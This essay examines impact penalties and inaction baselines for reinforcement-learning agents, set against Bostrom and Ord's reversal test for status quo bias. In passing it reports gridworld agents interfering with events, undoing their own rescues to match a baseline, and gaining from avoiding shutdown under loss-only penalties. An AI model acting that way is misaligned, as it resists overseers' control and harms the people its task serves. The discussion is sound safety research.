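# Status quo bias and the reversal test applied to inaction baselines for AI agents

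## How impact penalties measure change from a baseline

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's task reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. Researchers developed the idea for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Measuring the change requires a state of the world to compare with, called the baseline. Most proposals derive the baseline from the default course, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing.

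The default course of events includes leaking pipes and epidemics as well as clocks and breakfasts, so a penalty for departing from it seems to favor that course, harms included. Philosophers call a similar human habit status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the reversal test to detect it. Whether the test reveals such a bias in an impact penalty depends on how the penalty works and why researchers designed it that way.

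### Why designers penalise change in general

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example, a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the straight path is quicker and breaking the vase doesn't change the reward. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalize breaking it, but the robot could also short electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can foresee every such hazard. An objective that mentions one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a major disruption elsewhere.

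Longer lists of safety constraints don't help much. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, call the explicit listing of such constraints labour-intensive and brittle. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, extend this point to very powerful systems. An agent told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet, and each clause the designer adds ("and don't kill anyone") requires more clauses as the agent becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose penalising change itself, so that the penalty also covers effects the designer didn't think of.

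A penalty on all change also falls on improvements, so its defenders need a reason to expect it to do more good than harm. Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects should be negative on average because they disturb "a status quo state that may reflect human preferences". Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans rely on the same premise in their 2021 review of the field, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They reason that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better. This premise is plausible for a tidy office but much less so for a flooded one. Amodei and colleagues also concede that change is only a stand-in for harm to others, so an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

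### The penalty formula

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step, leaving out the time subscripts, as

r(s, a) − β·d(s; s′)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, where a state is a full description of the environment at one moment. In the second term, s is the actual state after the action, s′ is the baseline state, and d is the deviation measure, a formula that turns the difference between them into a number. The scaling parameter β sets how much task reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

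Suppose an agent gets a reward of 50 for crossing a room, loses 1 if it takes the time to walk around a vase, and causes a deviation of 0.1 if it breaks the vase. If β is 30, breaking the vase adds a penalty of 3 and avoids a loss of only 1, so the agent walks around. Now suppose the task is to make an omelette, also for a reward of 50, and breaking the eggs also causes a deviation of 0.1. The agent still breaks them, because a net reward of 47 is better than nothing. A strict rule against ever making the starting state unreachable could not treat the two cases differently. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, an agent under that rule could not cook an omelette for any reward.

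Armstrong and Levinstein had used nearly the same form, U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ sets the weight on impact. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that no success at the task could outweigh unlimited impact. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, loosely interpret the scaling parameter as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified. On that reading, the penalty protects against a misspecified reward, and a designer who trusted the reward completely would set the parameter to zero.

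To compute what would have happened without the agent, the designer also needs an action that stands for doing nothing. This is the no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as the agent being off for that step. (Such an action is easy to find for a robot in a toy grid and hard to find for one at the wheel of a moving car.)

### Three baselines in one office

For example, someone switches on a robot in an office at 9:00 and asks it to fetch a parcel. A clerk is eating a sandwich, and a leak in the ceiling has begun to drip onto a box of files. At 9:02 the robot pushes a chair away from the door to get through. By 9:05 the clerk has finished the sandwich and the files are wet. The robot's penalty at 9:05 depends on which of the following versions of the room the designer compares with the actual one.

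| | Sandwich | Files | Chair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual room at 9:05 | eaten | wet | moved |
| Starting-state baseline | whole | dry | by the door |
| Inaction baseline | eaten | wet | by the door |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | eaten | wet | moved |

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It is simple, and it works where the agent is the only source of change. In the office, however, it penalizes the robot when the clerk eats breakfast. The robot can keep its penalty down by taking the sandwich away before the clerk finishes it. The literature calls this interference, which means stopping events the agent did not cause in order to keep the world close to the baseline. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that an agent with such a penalty would resist the actions of other agents and the natural evolution of its environment. Turner and colleagues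 give the moving hands of a clock as an example. Moving the files out of the drip would also be interference by this definition, even though nobody in the office would object.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since it began. The clerk eats and the roof leaks with or without the robot, so only the chair adds to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein define inaction more radically, as the agent never having been switched on. They imagine the switch-on signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Impact is then the difference between the world given that the signal arrives and the world given that the gas blocks it. Later work mostly uses an unbroken run of no-ops instead. Lindner and colleagues note that the two definitions can give different baselines, because an agent's mere presence can influence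 its surroundings. A clerk who sees a robot standing idle may wait for it to fetch the parcel, when he would otherwise have gone himself.

The inaction baseline penalizes the robot at every step until it puts the chair back. Putting it back is an example of what researchers call offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own earlier effects to return to the baseline. With a chair, this is harmless and may be considerate. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, worry about offsets that come late, after other people have made decisions that depend on the change. For example, if a visitor has sat down in the chair, the robot should leave it where it is.

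Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the incentive to offset. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had replaced only its last action with doing nothing. The robot is penalized once, when it pushes the chair, because the moved chair is part of the baseline from the next step on. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent sets a vase on a conveyor belt that will later drop it, the vase is still intact when the penalty for that action is calculated, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Inaction rollouts fix this problem. The designer simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline, and compares them. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for putting it on the belt.

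### Two ways to measure the deviation

The obvious way to measure impact is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But once any irreversible event has made the baseline unreachable, this measure is at its maximum, so it gives the same value whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s: it is γ raised to the power of the number of steps that the best route takes (on average, if chance plays a part), with γ a discount factor of at most 1, and it is 0 if no route exists. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. For a world with N possible states,

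RR(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The penalty before scaling is the average loss in reachability over all states the world could be in. The loss for each state is how easily the agent could reach it from the baseline minus how easily the agent can reach it from the actual state, or zero if the state has become easier to reach. In a world of four states with γ set to 1, only the existence of a route matters. If the agent could reach all four states from the baseline and can now reach two, the penalty before scaling is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.5. Breaking a second vase makes more states unreachable and raises the penalty.

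The attainable utility measure of Turner and colleagues puts reward functions in place of states. A reward function here is any rule that assigns points to what happens, and Vᵢ(s) is the most that the agent could collect under rule i starting from s. For a set of N rules,

AU(s; s′) = (1/N) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

The penalty is the average amount by which the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals has changed, up or down. These goals need not include what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, using thirty per trial by default, and report that as few as five were enough. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals change together. For example, an agent that wedges a crate into a corner makes many unrelated goals harder to achieve.

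Both measures are weighted sums of f(d), where d is now a single difference in value, baseline minus actual, and f is the summary function. Setting f(d) = max(d, 0) gives a loss-only penalty, which counts decreases in value or options and ignores increases. Setting f(d) = |d| gives a symmetric penalty, which counts change in either direction. If the robot opens a cupboard and gains access to tools, d is negative, say −0.2, so the loss-only function returns 0 and the symmetric one returns 0.2. Relative reachability is loss-only in its original form and attainable utility is symmetric, but a designer can pair either function with either measure. Turner and colleagues chose symmetry because an agent that avoids shutdown ends up able to do more than one that accepts it, and a loss-only penalty would leave that gain unpenalized, as it did in an off-switch experiment by Krakovna and colleagues.

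Neither formula contains a term for anyone's welfare. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical because they measure what the agent itself could still bring about, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise notes that attainable utility protects the agent's own options. If files get wet, the damage counts only to the extent that the robot could have done something with dry ones.

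### The sushi and vase experiments

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in gridworlds, toy environments where an agent moves one square at a time on a small grid. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, a basic method that stores an estimated value for every action in every state. They trained it for 10,000 episodes per run and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they tried values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best. They scaled the scores so that 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired behaviour.

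The sushi environment is a restaurant with a conveyor belt that moves a dish one square after every action of the agent. If the dish reaches the end, a hungry customer eats it. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With no penalty the agent scored 0.8, meaning it usually left the dish alone. With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility it scored 0, for the same reason as in the office example. Once the customer has eaten, every state that contains the dish is out of reach, and the agent can prevent that loss by removing the dish from the belt. With the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines, the agent scored close to 1 under all penalties. The cruder unreachability measure did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, because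 the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and could not influence any choice.

In the vase environment, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. An episode lasts 20 steps. The desired behaviour is to remove the vase and then stay put, and an agent with no penalty almost always did this, scoring 0.98. The starting-state baseline also did well, as expected, since the vase is intact in the starting state. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so once the agent has rescued it, the state differs from the baseline for the rest of the episode. With discounted relative reachability, the agent scored 0. It took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. Every symmetric penalty produced the same behaviour.

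Loss-only penalties without discounting did not lead to offsetting. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so with γ = 1 the agent has lost no options and has nothing to offset. Discounted attainable utility with the loss-only function gave a mixed result, which the researchers attributed to convergence problems. With the stepwise inaction baseline, no penalty led to offsetting, because the agent is penalized for each transition only once, in the same step in which it receives the reward.

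These small experiments from 2018 and 2019 isolate incentives more than they predict how any deployed system would behave. The agent had a perfect model of what each no-op would lead to. In the sushi world, both routes were also equally long, so even a tiny penalty could make the agent interfere. If interfering took longer, a weak penalty might not have that effect. The failures are still informative because the researchers picked the best β for every penalty, so a score of 0 means that no value they tried did better.

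A follow-up paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), found the same pattern with a different method, which rewards an agent for remaining able to complete possible later tasks. Without a baseline, the agent interfered with the sushi once per episode on average, and with one it never did. With a neural-network approximation of the method, the rate fell from 0.64 to 0.05. The paper also returned from the stepwise baseline to the plain inaction baseline, because the stepwise version gives an agent no reason to prevent a delayed harm once it has been penalized for setting that harm in motion.

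### Why researchers adopted the inaction baselines

Researchers stopped using the starting state as the baseline because of interference, which Krakovna and colleagues formally defined in 2020. Under their definition, the auxiliary reward (the part meant to prevent side effects) creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some other policy earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. An agent should depart from the baseline policy only for the sake of its task.

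The definition does not require the default course to be good. Krakovna and colleagues write that the baseline policy represents what happens by default, "rather than a safe course of action". Doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but the agent does not cause them, so they are not its side effects and the baseline filters them out. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, which is separate from performance. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still follows the convention, adopting the stepwise inaction baseline after rejecting the starting state as a baseline because that would penalise changes the agent did not make.

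Some researchers don't treat the baseline as neutral. Leike and colleagues warned in 2017 that the inaction baseline is a problem when inaction leads to an undesirable outcome, since the agent may avoid pursuing its objective or restore the bad outcome afterwards. Lindner and colleagues argue that the baseline should represent a safe policy, not just describe the default. Turner and colleagues observe that choosing any baseline involves an assumption about how the world comes to be well arranged for the designer's true goals. With the starting state, the assumption is that the world is already in order when the agent arrives. With the inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way will put the world in order if the agent doesn't interfere. With the stepwise version, it is that those processes will keep doing so in response to what the agent does. A designer may therefore choose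 an inaction baseline only to keep the agent from snatching sushi, but end up with a penalty that makes most sense if the world would become well arranged without the agent's help.

In the office, the files get wet if the robot does nothing, so both inaction baselines include wet files, just as they include the clerk eating a breakfast sandwich. Neither baseline's definition distinguishes the breakfast, which the clerk wants, from the leak, which nobody wants. A robot on its way to the parcel could push the box of files out of the drip in a single step. How does the choice of baseline treat a harm already under way, and could the designer defend that treatment?

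## Status quo bias and the two reversal tests

Whether a designer can defend a baseline that includes wet files depends on how one tells a reasonable preference for the existing course of things from a biased one. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) developed a way to do this for a different dispute, about whether a medically safe and affordable technology that could raise human intelligence would have good or bad long-term consequences. Calculation can't settle the dispute, because nobody can predict all the consequences or say exactly how to value them. Both sides rely on intuition, so Bostrom and Ord looked for a way to check those intuitions.

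They suspected that much of the opposition came from status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for the status quo. People can also have good reasons to keep what they have. In one well-known experiment, researchers gave some students a decorated mug and others a large chocolate bar, then offered everyone the chance to swap. About 90% kept what they had, although random allocation should have left roughly half of them with the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord don't count this as a clear case of bias, because the students may have grown attached to their gifts, and it isn't irrational to keep something one has come to like.

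Bostrom and Ord are concerned with an error of judgement, in which someone wrongly thinks one option is better than another because it is the status quo. Attachment to the present arrangement is a weaker excuse when someone judges whether a policy would be good for society, because that judgement requires more than reporting a personal liking. Other people's attachments still count among the policy's consequences, but the judge can overestimate them too.

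### Evidence from portfolios, power cuts and rents

Samuelson and Zeckhauser reported the classic experiments in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave 486 students, most in the first year of an MBA, a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. In one question, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and must choose among four investments. In the neutral version, the inheritance is a sum of money and all four options are new. In the other versions, a significant part of the inheritance is already in one of the four, and the text states that the taxes and commissions from any change are insignificant. Each student saw only one version. The percentages choosing each investment were as follows.

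| Investment | When it was the status quo | In the neutral version | When another option was the status quo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate-risk company | 39 | 32 | 29 |
| High-risk company | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| Treasury bills | 29 | 18 | 17 |
| Municipal bonds | 47 | 32 | 21 |

Every investment was chosen most often when it was the status quo. But the groups were small (only 18 students saw the version in which the moderate-risk company was the status quo), and only municipal bonds showed a statistically significant difference between the first and last columns. In a version with three options, the moderate-risk company was chosen slightly less often when it was the status quo. The pattern is more convincing across the whole questionnaire. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers and estimated that if a share N of people would choose an option in the neutral version, 0.17 + 0.83N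 would choose it as the status quo and 0.83N would choose it as an alternative. Two options that would split the vote evenly in the neutral version would therefore split it about 59 to 41 in favor of whichever was the status quo.

Another of their questions reversed the direction of a change. Students imagined running a consulting firm. One group had offices in an older building and named the largest rent increase they would accept to move to a newer, better-located one. The other group already had offices in the newer building and named the rent cut they would need to move to the older one. In both cases, the new landlord would pay for the move. On a common scale, students valued the newer building's advantage at 10.1% of the rent when they would be moving into it and at 22.4% when they would be moving out.

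The status quo also influenced choices along a continuous scale. Students in the role of water commissioner divided scarce water between a town and its farmers, knowing how the previous commissioner had divided it. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the predecessor had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the predecessor had given it 300,000. This influence is not obviously irrational, since a predecessor's decision may be evidence of what the town needs, although the students also had figures on demand from both the town and the farmers.

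Real customers show a similar pattern. Bostrom and Ord cite a 1991 study by Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo, who surveyed electricity customers in California. One group had much more reliable service than the other. The researchers offered each group six combinations of reliability and price, including its current service. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% chose the better service at the higher price. It is hard to believe that both groups happened to have the service that suited them best. Still, some customers had presumably adapted to their service, for instance by buying candles or coming to depend on a freezer.

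In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions with two online samples of 311 and 316 Americans. They estimated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. Their results supported the bias in three of the four questions, most strongly when participants divided a road-safety budget. The bias also appeared when participants chose a college job or an investment portfolio, though many of the individual differences in those two questions were not significant. It was weak or absent when they chose the colour of a car. Xiao and colleagues accept that the bias exists but urge caution about calling it pervasive.

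They also suggest why the car might differ. The buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the colour, and knows what the new colour will be like. Someone who changes jobs has to move house and find new friends, and may end up disliking the job. The original question did not mention these costs, but participants could easily have assumed them. Xiao and colleagues could not test this explanation. If it is right, some of what looks like bias in these experiments is ordinary caution about costs and risks, and should not be called "inappropriate".

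### Separating the status quo from inaction

In most of these experiments, a person keeps the status quo by doing nothing. An apparent preference for the status quo could therefore be omission bias, a preference for harm caused by not acting over a smaller harm caused by acting (researchers have since reported this bias in language models too). In earlier work, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron had found that many people would not vaccinate a child against a disease that kills 10 in 10,000, even when the vaccine killed only 5 in 10,000. To tell the two biases apart, their paper *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992) used cases in which change happens unless someone acts.

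Ritov and Baron had 20 undergraduates read five stories and rank the characters by how bad each would feel. In one story, Frank's investment manager asks whether he would object to a switch from Company B to Company A. He doesn't object, and he later learns that he would have been $1,200 better off with his old shares. Henry gets a similar question, objects and keeps his shares, and later learns that he would have been $1,200 better off with the new ones. The comparison tests whether people expect a loss to feel worse when it follows from a change, as Frank's does, or from an action, as Henry's does. In most of the stories, 14 of the 20 students expected the person who had acted to keep things the same to feel worse than the person who had let them change. Four leaned the other way.

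A second experiment tested choices instead of feelings. Fifty students chose between pairs of similar options, such as two repayment plans for a student loan. Ritov and Baron varied which option was the current one and, independently, which would come about if the student did nothing. When students chose differently in two versions that differed only in which option required action, they favoured the option that required none in 72% of cases. When they chose differently in two versions that differed only in which option was current, they favoured the current one in 51% of cases, about as often as chance would produce. But that figure rose to 62% when both options required action.

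In a third experiment, 25 students first chose between two options without a status quo. Ritov and Baron then told them that one option was current and would be replaced by the other unless they objected. When students had preferred the option now described as current, they let it go without objecting 27% of the time, but when they had preferred the incoming option, they objected to the change only 10% of the time. The same students also adjusted two options until they were equally attractive, a task with no "do nothing" answer. In this task, whether one of the options was the status quo made no consistent difference.

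Ritov and Baron conclude that omission bias explains at least part of what others had called status quo bias. Their samples were small and the stakes imaginary, and Ritov and Baron note that participants had little chance to get used to the supposed status quo. Xiao and colleagues cite some later evidence that the two biases operate independently. It seems safest to treat them as two tendencies that usually favour the same option. They favour different options when things will change unless someone intervenes, as when a roof has begun to leak.

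### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord start by asking people who think that raising human intelligence would be bad whether it would be good to lower it by an equally safe method. Almost everyone would say no. But anyone who rejects both changes has to believe that human intelligence happens to be at a local optimum, a level from which a small step in either direction makes things worse. It is fair to ask why the present level should be one.

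In its general form, the reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a certain parameter would make things worse overall. If they think that changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse overall, they have to explain "why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test is based on probability. Imagine an office where comfort falls by one point for every degree the temperature differs from 21°C. At 17°C, a slightly warmer room would be better, and at 24°C, a slightly cooler one would be. 21°C is the only temperature from which a small change in either direction reduces comfort. The graph for a real parameter may have several peaks, but most points will still lie on a slope. It would therefore be a surprising coincidence for the office temperature to be at a peak if nobody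 chose it. It would not be surprising if someone had set the thermostat to suit the people who work there, and that gives anyone defending the present temperature a good answer to the test.

Bostrom and Ord apply the test to a report on life extension by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council worried about the effects of much longer lives and even wondered whether lifespans had already grown too long. It added that it would not favour shorter lives either, and that it did not consider the present average ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse than the present one, the council should explain why. But they think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test. He opposes genetic enhancement because parents should be "open to the unbidden", and he seems to believe that parents already control their children too much. Since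 he would welcome less control, he doesn't have to claim that the present amount is best.

### Four ways to meet the test

Bostrom and Ord reject four explanations that an opponent of cognitive enhancement might offer, but they accept that each could succeed in other cases.

An opponent might first appeal to evolution. The ratio of heart size to body size, for example, is probably close to a local optimum, because people with a worse ratio would have left fewer descendants. But this argument works only if the trait has the same function and trade-offs today as in the Pleistocene, evolution has had time to find the best value, and what helped people reproduce also makes lives go well. Bostrom and Ord argue that intelligence does not meet these conditions. A large brain uses a lot of energy, which mattered when food was scarce but matters little now. The birth canal limited the size of a baby's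 head until surgeons could perform caesarean sections. Literacy and long periods of abstract thought are useful today but were not on the savanna. Some useful combinations of genes may never have arisen by chance. Natural selection also favours whatever spreads genes, which may include a capacity for cruelty.

Transition costs could justify keeping the present value even if another would be better. Few people doubt that the metric system is superior, but the United States might still be right to keep its own units, because the costs of switching could exceed the benefits. Cognitive enhancement might likewise require schools to rewrite their curricula and lead legislators to revise tax codes they had kept simple for less able taxpayers. Bostrom and Ord answer that society would bear these costs once but benefit permanently, and that schools rewrite curricula for trivial reasons anyway. They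 admit that nobody can add up all these costs and benefits, so the comparison rests on intuition, which status quo bias could distort again. This is one of their reasons for devising a second test.

Someone who appeals to risk also concedes that the present value may not be best. They may think a change would probably help but would do great damage if it went wrong. Bostrom and Ord accept this reasoning when the expected losses exceed the expected gains. An even chance of gaining 10 or losing 30 has an expected value of −10, so it would be better to leave things alone. An even chance of gaining 30 or losing 10 has an expected value of +10, so the uncertainty is no reason to refuse. Bostrom and Ord think that people tend to imagine the losses from enhancement more vividly than the gains. They picture a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to raise its intelligence to our level. The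 tribe could not have foreseen science or literature, or the pleasures they would bring. Even someone who gives extra weight to losses must count the risks that enhancement would reduce, such as pandemics that cleverer people might prevent.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, is not persuaded by the example of the tribe. He agrees that its members would probably live longer with modern intelligence. But he points to evidence that people in pre-industrial groups are at least as happy as people in industrial societies, and sees no good reason to think the enhanced tribe would be happier. This weakens the example, but doubting that the tribe would have gained from the change does not restore the appeal to risk, which requires showing that the tribe should have expected to lose by it.

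The remaining explanation comes from person-affecting ethics. On this view, we ought to benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide, but we have no general reason to create happier people in place of other possible people. If so, the excellent lives of enhanced children are no argument for creating them. Bostrom and Ord reply that hardly anyone would approve of deliberately selecting embryos with disorders that cause severe cognitive disability. Anyone who rejects that should explain why their reason doesn't also favour selecting for higher intelligence. For example, a more capable younger generation may take better care of people alive today when they grow old. The reply is simpler for people who already exist. Nobody thinks it would be harmless to eat lead paint and become slightly less intelligent, so a slight gain should be welcome unless the present level is just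 right. A very large gain might turn someone into a different person, but children also change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks that is bad for them.

### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord base their second test on a story. A hazardous chemical has entered the water supply. Nobody can remove it and there is no other water, so everyone will suffer mild brain damage. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water. The brain damage will gradually heal while the therapy keeps working, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster. The question is whether they should add more of the chemical to the water to prevent this.

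The proposal is absurd. Suppose the original level of intelligence is 100. The poison alone would lower it to 95, but the therapy keeps it at 100. When the poison disappears, the level rises to 105. Anyone who refuses to add more poison prefers 105 to 100, all things considered. But people would also have reached 105 if they had taken the therapy without any poison. If 105 is better than 100 in the story, it should be better in the actual world too, unless the two cases differ in a relevant way.

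The double reversal test generalises the story to anyone who thinks that both increasing and decreasing a parameter would be bad overall. They first consider whether it would be good to intervene to keep the parameter where it is if some natural factor threatened to move it in one direction. If so, they then consider whether it would be good to undo the intervention if the natural factor were later about to vanish. If not, there is a strong but not conclusive case for making the first intervention even without the natural factor.

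The test works because "the status quo" can mean two things. It can mean the parameter's present value, which people preserve by taking the therapy, or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which they preserve later by leaving the water alone. In an ordinary debate about enhancement, preserving either one means choosing the same option, since intelligence will stay roughly where it is if nobody acts. In the story, preserving each one requires a different option, so someone whose intuitions merely follow the status quo cannot preserve both.

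Bostrom and Ord claim that this test is stronger than the simple one because a person answering the second question has already taken the four explanations into account. Rising intelligence would require new school curricula and carry the same unknown risks in the poisoned world too, so someone who still refuses to add poison has accepted both. Bostrom and Ord also consider two differences between the cases. People in the story would have had years to get used to the therapy, which might spare them some discomfort, but this difference seems too small to decide the matter. The therapy might also set a less dangerous precedent than deliberate enhancement. They respond to the worry about precedent by imagining a series of disasters, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, until intelligence is far above today's level. They ask at which point it would have been better to leave the damage untreated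 or to keep the poison in the water.

The double reversal test does not always favour change. Bostrom and Ord imagine making everyone four inches taller. This would have no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles suit the present range of heights. If something threatened to make people shorter, it might be sensible to give them growth hormone, and to stop if the threat passed. People would then want to undo the first intervention, so the test does not support making everyone taller.

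### Objections to the double test

Clarke remarked in 2016 that no philosopher seemed to have applied the double reversal test in published work, although the simple test had become popular. In 2009, Christian Weidemann objected that the double test can confuse matters, because the practical question about many enhancements may be whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs. Bostrom and Ord would answer that the second stage of the story includes those costs. That is true of the costs of living at a higher level, such as new curricula, but less so of the cost of the intervention itself, which people in the story have already paid when they face the second question. The omission matters little in Bostrom and Ord's own example, because they stipulate a cheap and safe therapy, but it could matter a great deal where the first intervention is expensive.

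People could also refuse the poison for reasons other than preferring 105 to 100. Undoing an intervention has its own drawbacks, and poisoning the public or operating on their brains is a repellent way to do it. Someone could think 100 slightly better than 105 and still not think the difference justifies such measures.

The refusal to add poison could also come partly from omission bias. At the second stage, intelligence rises if people do nothing, and Ritov and Baron's participants often let a change go ahead even when they had preferred the original option. We can check this by altering the story so that the poison stays in the water unless someone opens a valve to flush it out. Most people would presumably open the valve. Because the higher level now requires action and departs from the present value, neither omission bias nor status quo bias can explain that choice. The altered story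 also avoids the repellent means of adding poison. Bostrom and Ord's conclusion therefore seems to hold for intelligence, but anyone who applies the double test elsewhere should change which option requires action and see whether the answers stay the same.

### What the tests can and cannot establish

Both tests apply only to judgements about consequences. Someone who opposes enhancement because it would violate a right or a duty is not claiming that the present level of intelligence has the best consequences. Bostrom and Ord say they cannot fully address such objections. They can test only the part of an objection that depends on consequences. They also grant that raising intelligence may differ morally from allowing it to rise, even if the results are the same.

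The simple test is weaker when the proposed change is large. In the office at 17°C, raising the temperature by ten degrees would make it 27°C and lowering it by ten would make it 7°C. Someone who thinks 21°C is ideal could reasonably reject both, because both are further from 21°C than 17°C is. The wider the range between the two proposed values, the more likely it is to contain an optimum.

The two directions must also be real opposites in value. Bostrom and Ord give equality as an exception. If a person has exactly the average level of welfare, either raising or lowering their welfare makes society less equal. The average is therefore a local optimum with respect to equality alone, and someone who rejects both changes on that ground has shown no bias.

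Even where the test applies, it only shifts the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord write that people can meet the challenge in many cases, and that the method "will certainly not always favor change over the status quo". *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, a thesis written in reply to them, also treats the test as shifting the burden of proof. Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord should describe this burden more clearly and modify their account of the test. He also argues that they overlook a way to meet the burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose. Other philosophers have tried to widen the range of acceptable answers. Jacob Nebel and G. A. Cohen, for example, defend a rational form of conservatism about valuable things that already exist.

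Failing the test is better evidence that a judgement lacks support than that status quo bias produced it. Bostrom and Ord first say that failure gives us reason to suspect the bias, but later make the stronger claim that the "indictment" of bias stands unless the person can answer. A person who cannot justify a judgement may have reached it through omission bias, trust in someone else, or sound experience that is hard to put into words. Bostrom and Ord add that if people change their minds after taking the test, their earlier judgement must have been biased, but those people may have noticed a benefit they had overlooked.

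Alfred Nordmann rejected the whole procedure in 2007. He compared Bostrom and Ord's use of the burden of proof to the tactics of creationists, who claim their view is as good as evolutionary theory because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. Clarke thinks the comparison fails. Creationists ignore overwhelming evidence for evolution, and there is no comparable evidence against enhancement for Bostrom and Ord to ignore. Nordmann also complained that Bostrom and Ord neglect approaches to ethics based on neither consequences nor duties. They could accept this as another limit on the test's scope.

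His more interesting objection is that human beings are not sets of parameters to be optimised separately, without regard to their history. Bostrom and Ord can reply that they ask about overall consequences, which include the effects of one trait on all the others. This answers the charge that they ignore those effects, but it leaves a difficulty for their argument from probability, which a lock and its key can illustrate. If a locksmith makes one pin of the lock slightly longer or shorter, the key stops working. The pin's present length is a local optimum, but a different length would do equally well with a different key. The pin has the best length for this key because someone cut the key to fit it, not by coincidence.

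Many parameters in human life resemble the pin, because people have built other things around their present values. Height, Bostrom and Ord's own example, is one of them, since tailors and architects work with the heights people have. For such a parameter, it is not surprising that small changes in either direction are bad, at least until the surroundings adapt. But a defender of the status quo has to show that this fit exists. It doesn't exist for the leaking roof, because nobody stored the files in the office to suit the leak.

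## Does an impact penalty treat the default course as best?

A designer who penalizes a robot for pushing files out of a leak presumably doesn't think the files are better wet. Still, if two routes to the parcel are otherwise equally good and one would save the files, a robot with a symmetric penalty takes the route that leaves them in the leak. Bostrom and Ord would ask a person who made that choice to explain it. They wrote about human judgements, not AI agents, so the following objection extends their argument.

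1. Designers add an impact penalty because they expect the agent's behaviour to have better consequences with it than without it.
2. A symmetric penalty is zero when the world matches the baseline and grows with change in either direction. Between two plans that do the task equally well, the agent therefore picks the one that stays closer to the default course.
3. Nobody selected the default course for its good consequences.
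4. When a parameter can take many values, few of them are local optima, so a value that nobody selected is probably not one.
5. The designer therefore owes an explanation for penalizing change in both directions.

Like the reversal test itself, the objection does not apply to someone who holds that a machine should not alter other people's surroundings without permission, however good the result. But the published reasons for impact penalties are mostly about consequences. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, and Turner and colleagues want the agent to score well on the reward function its designers should have written.

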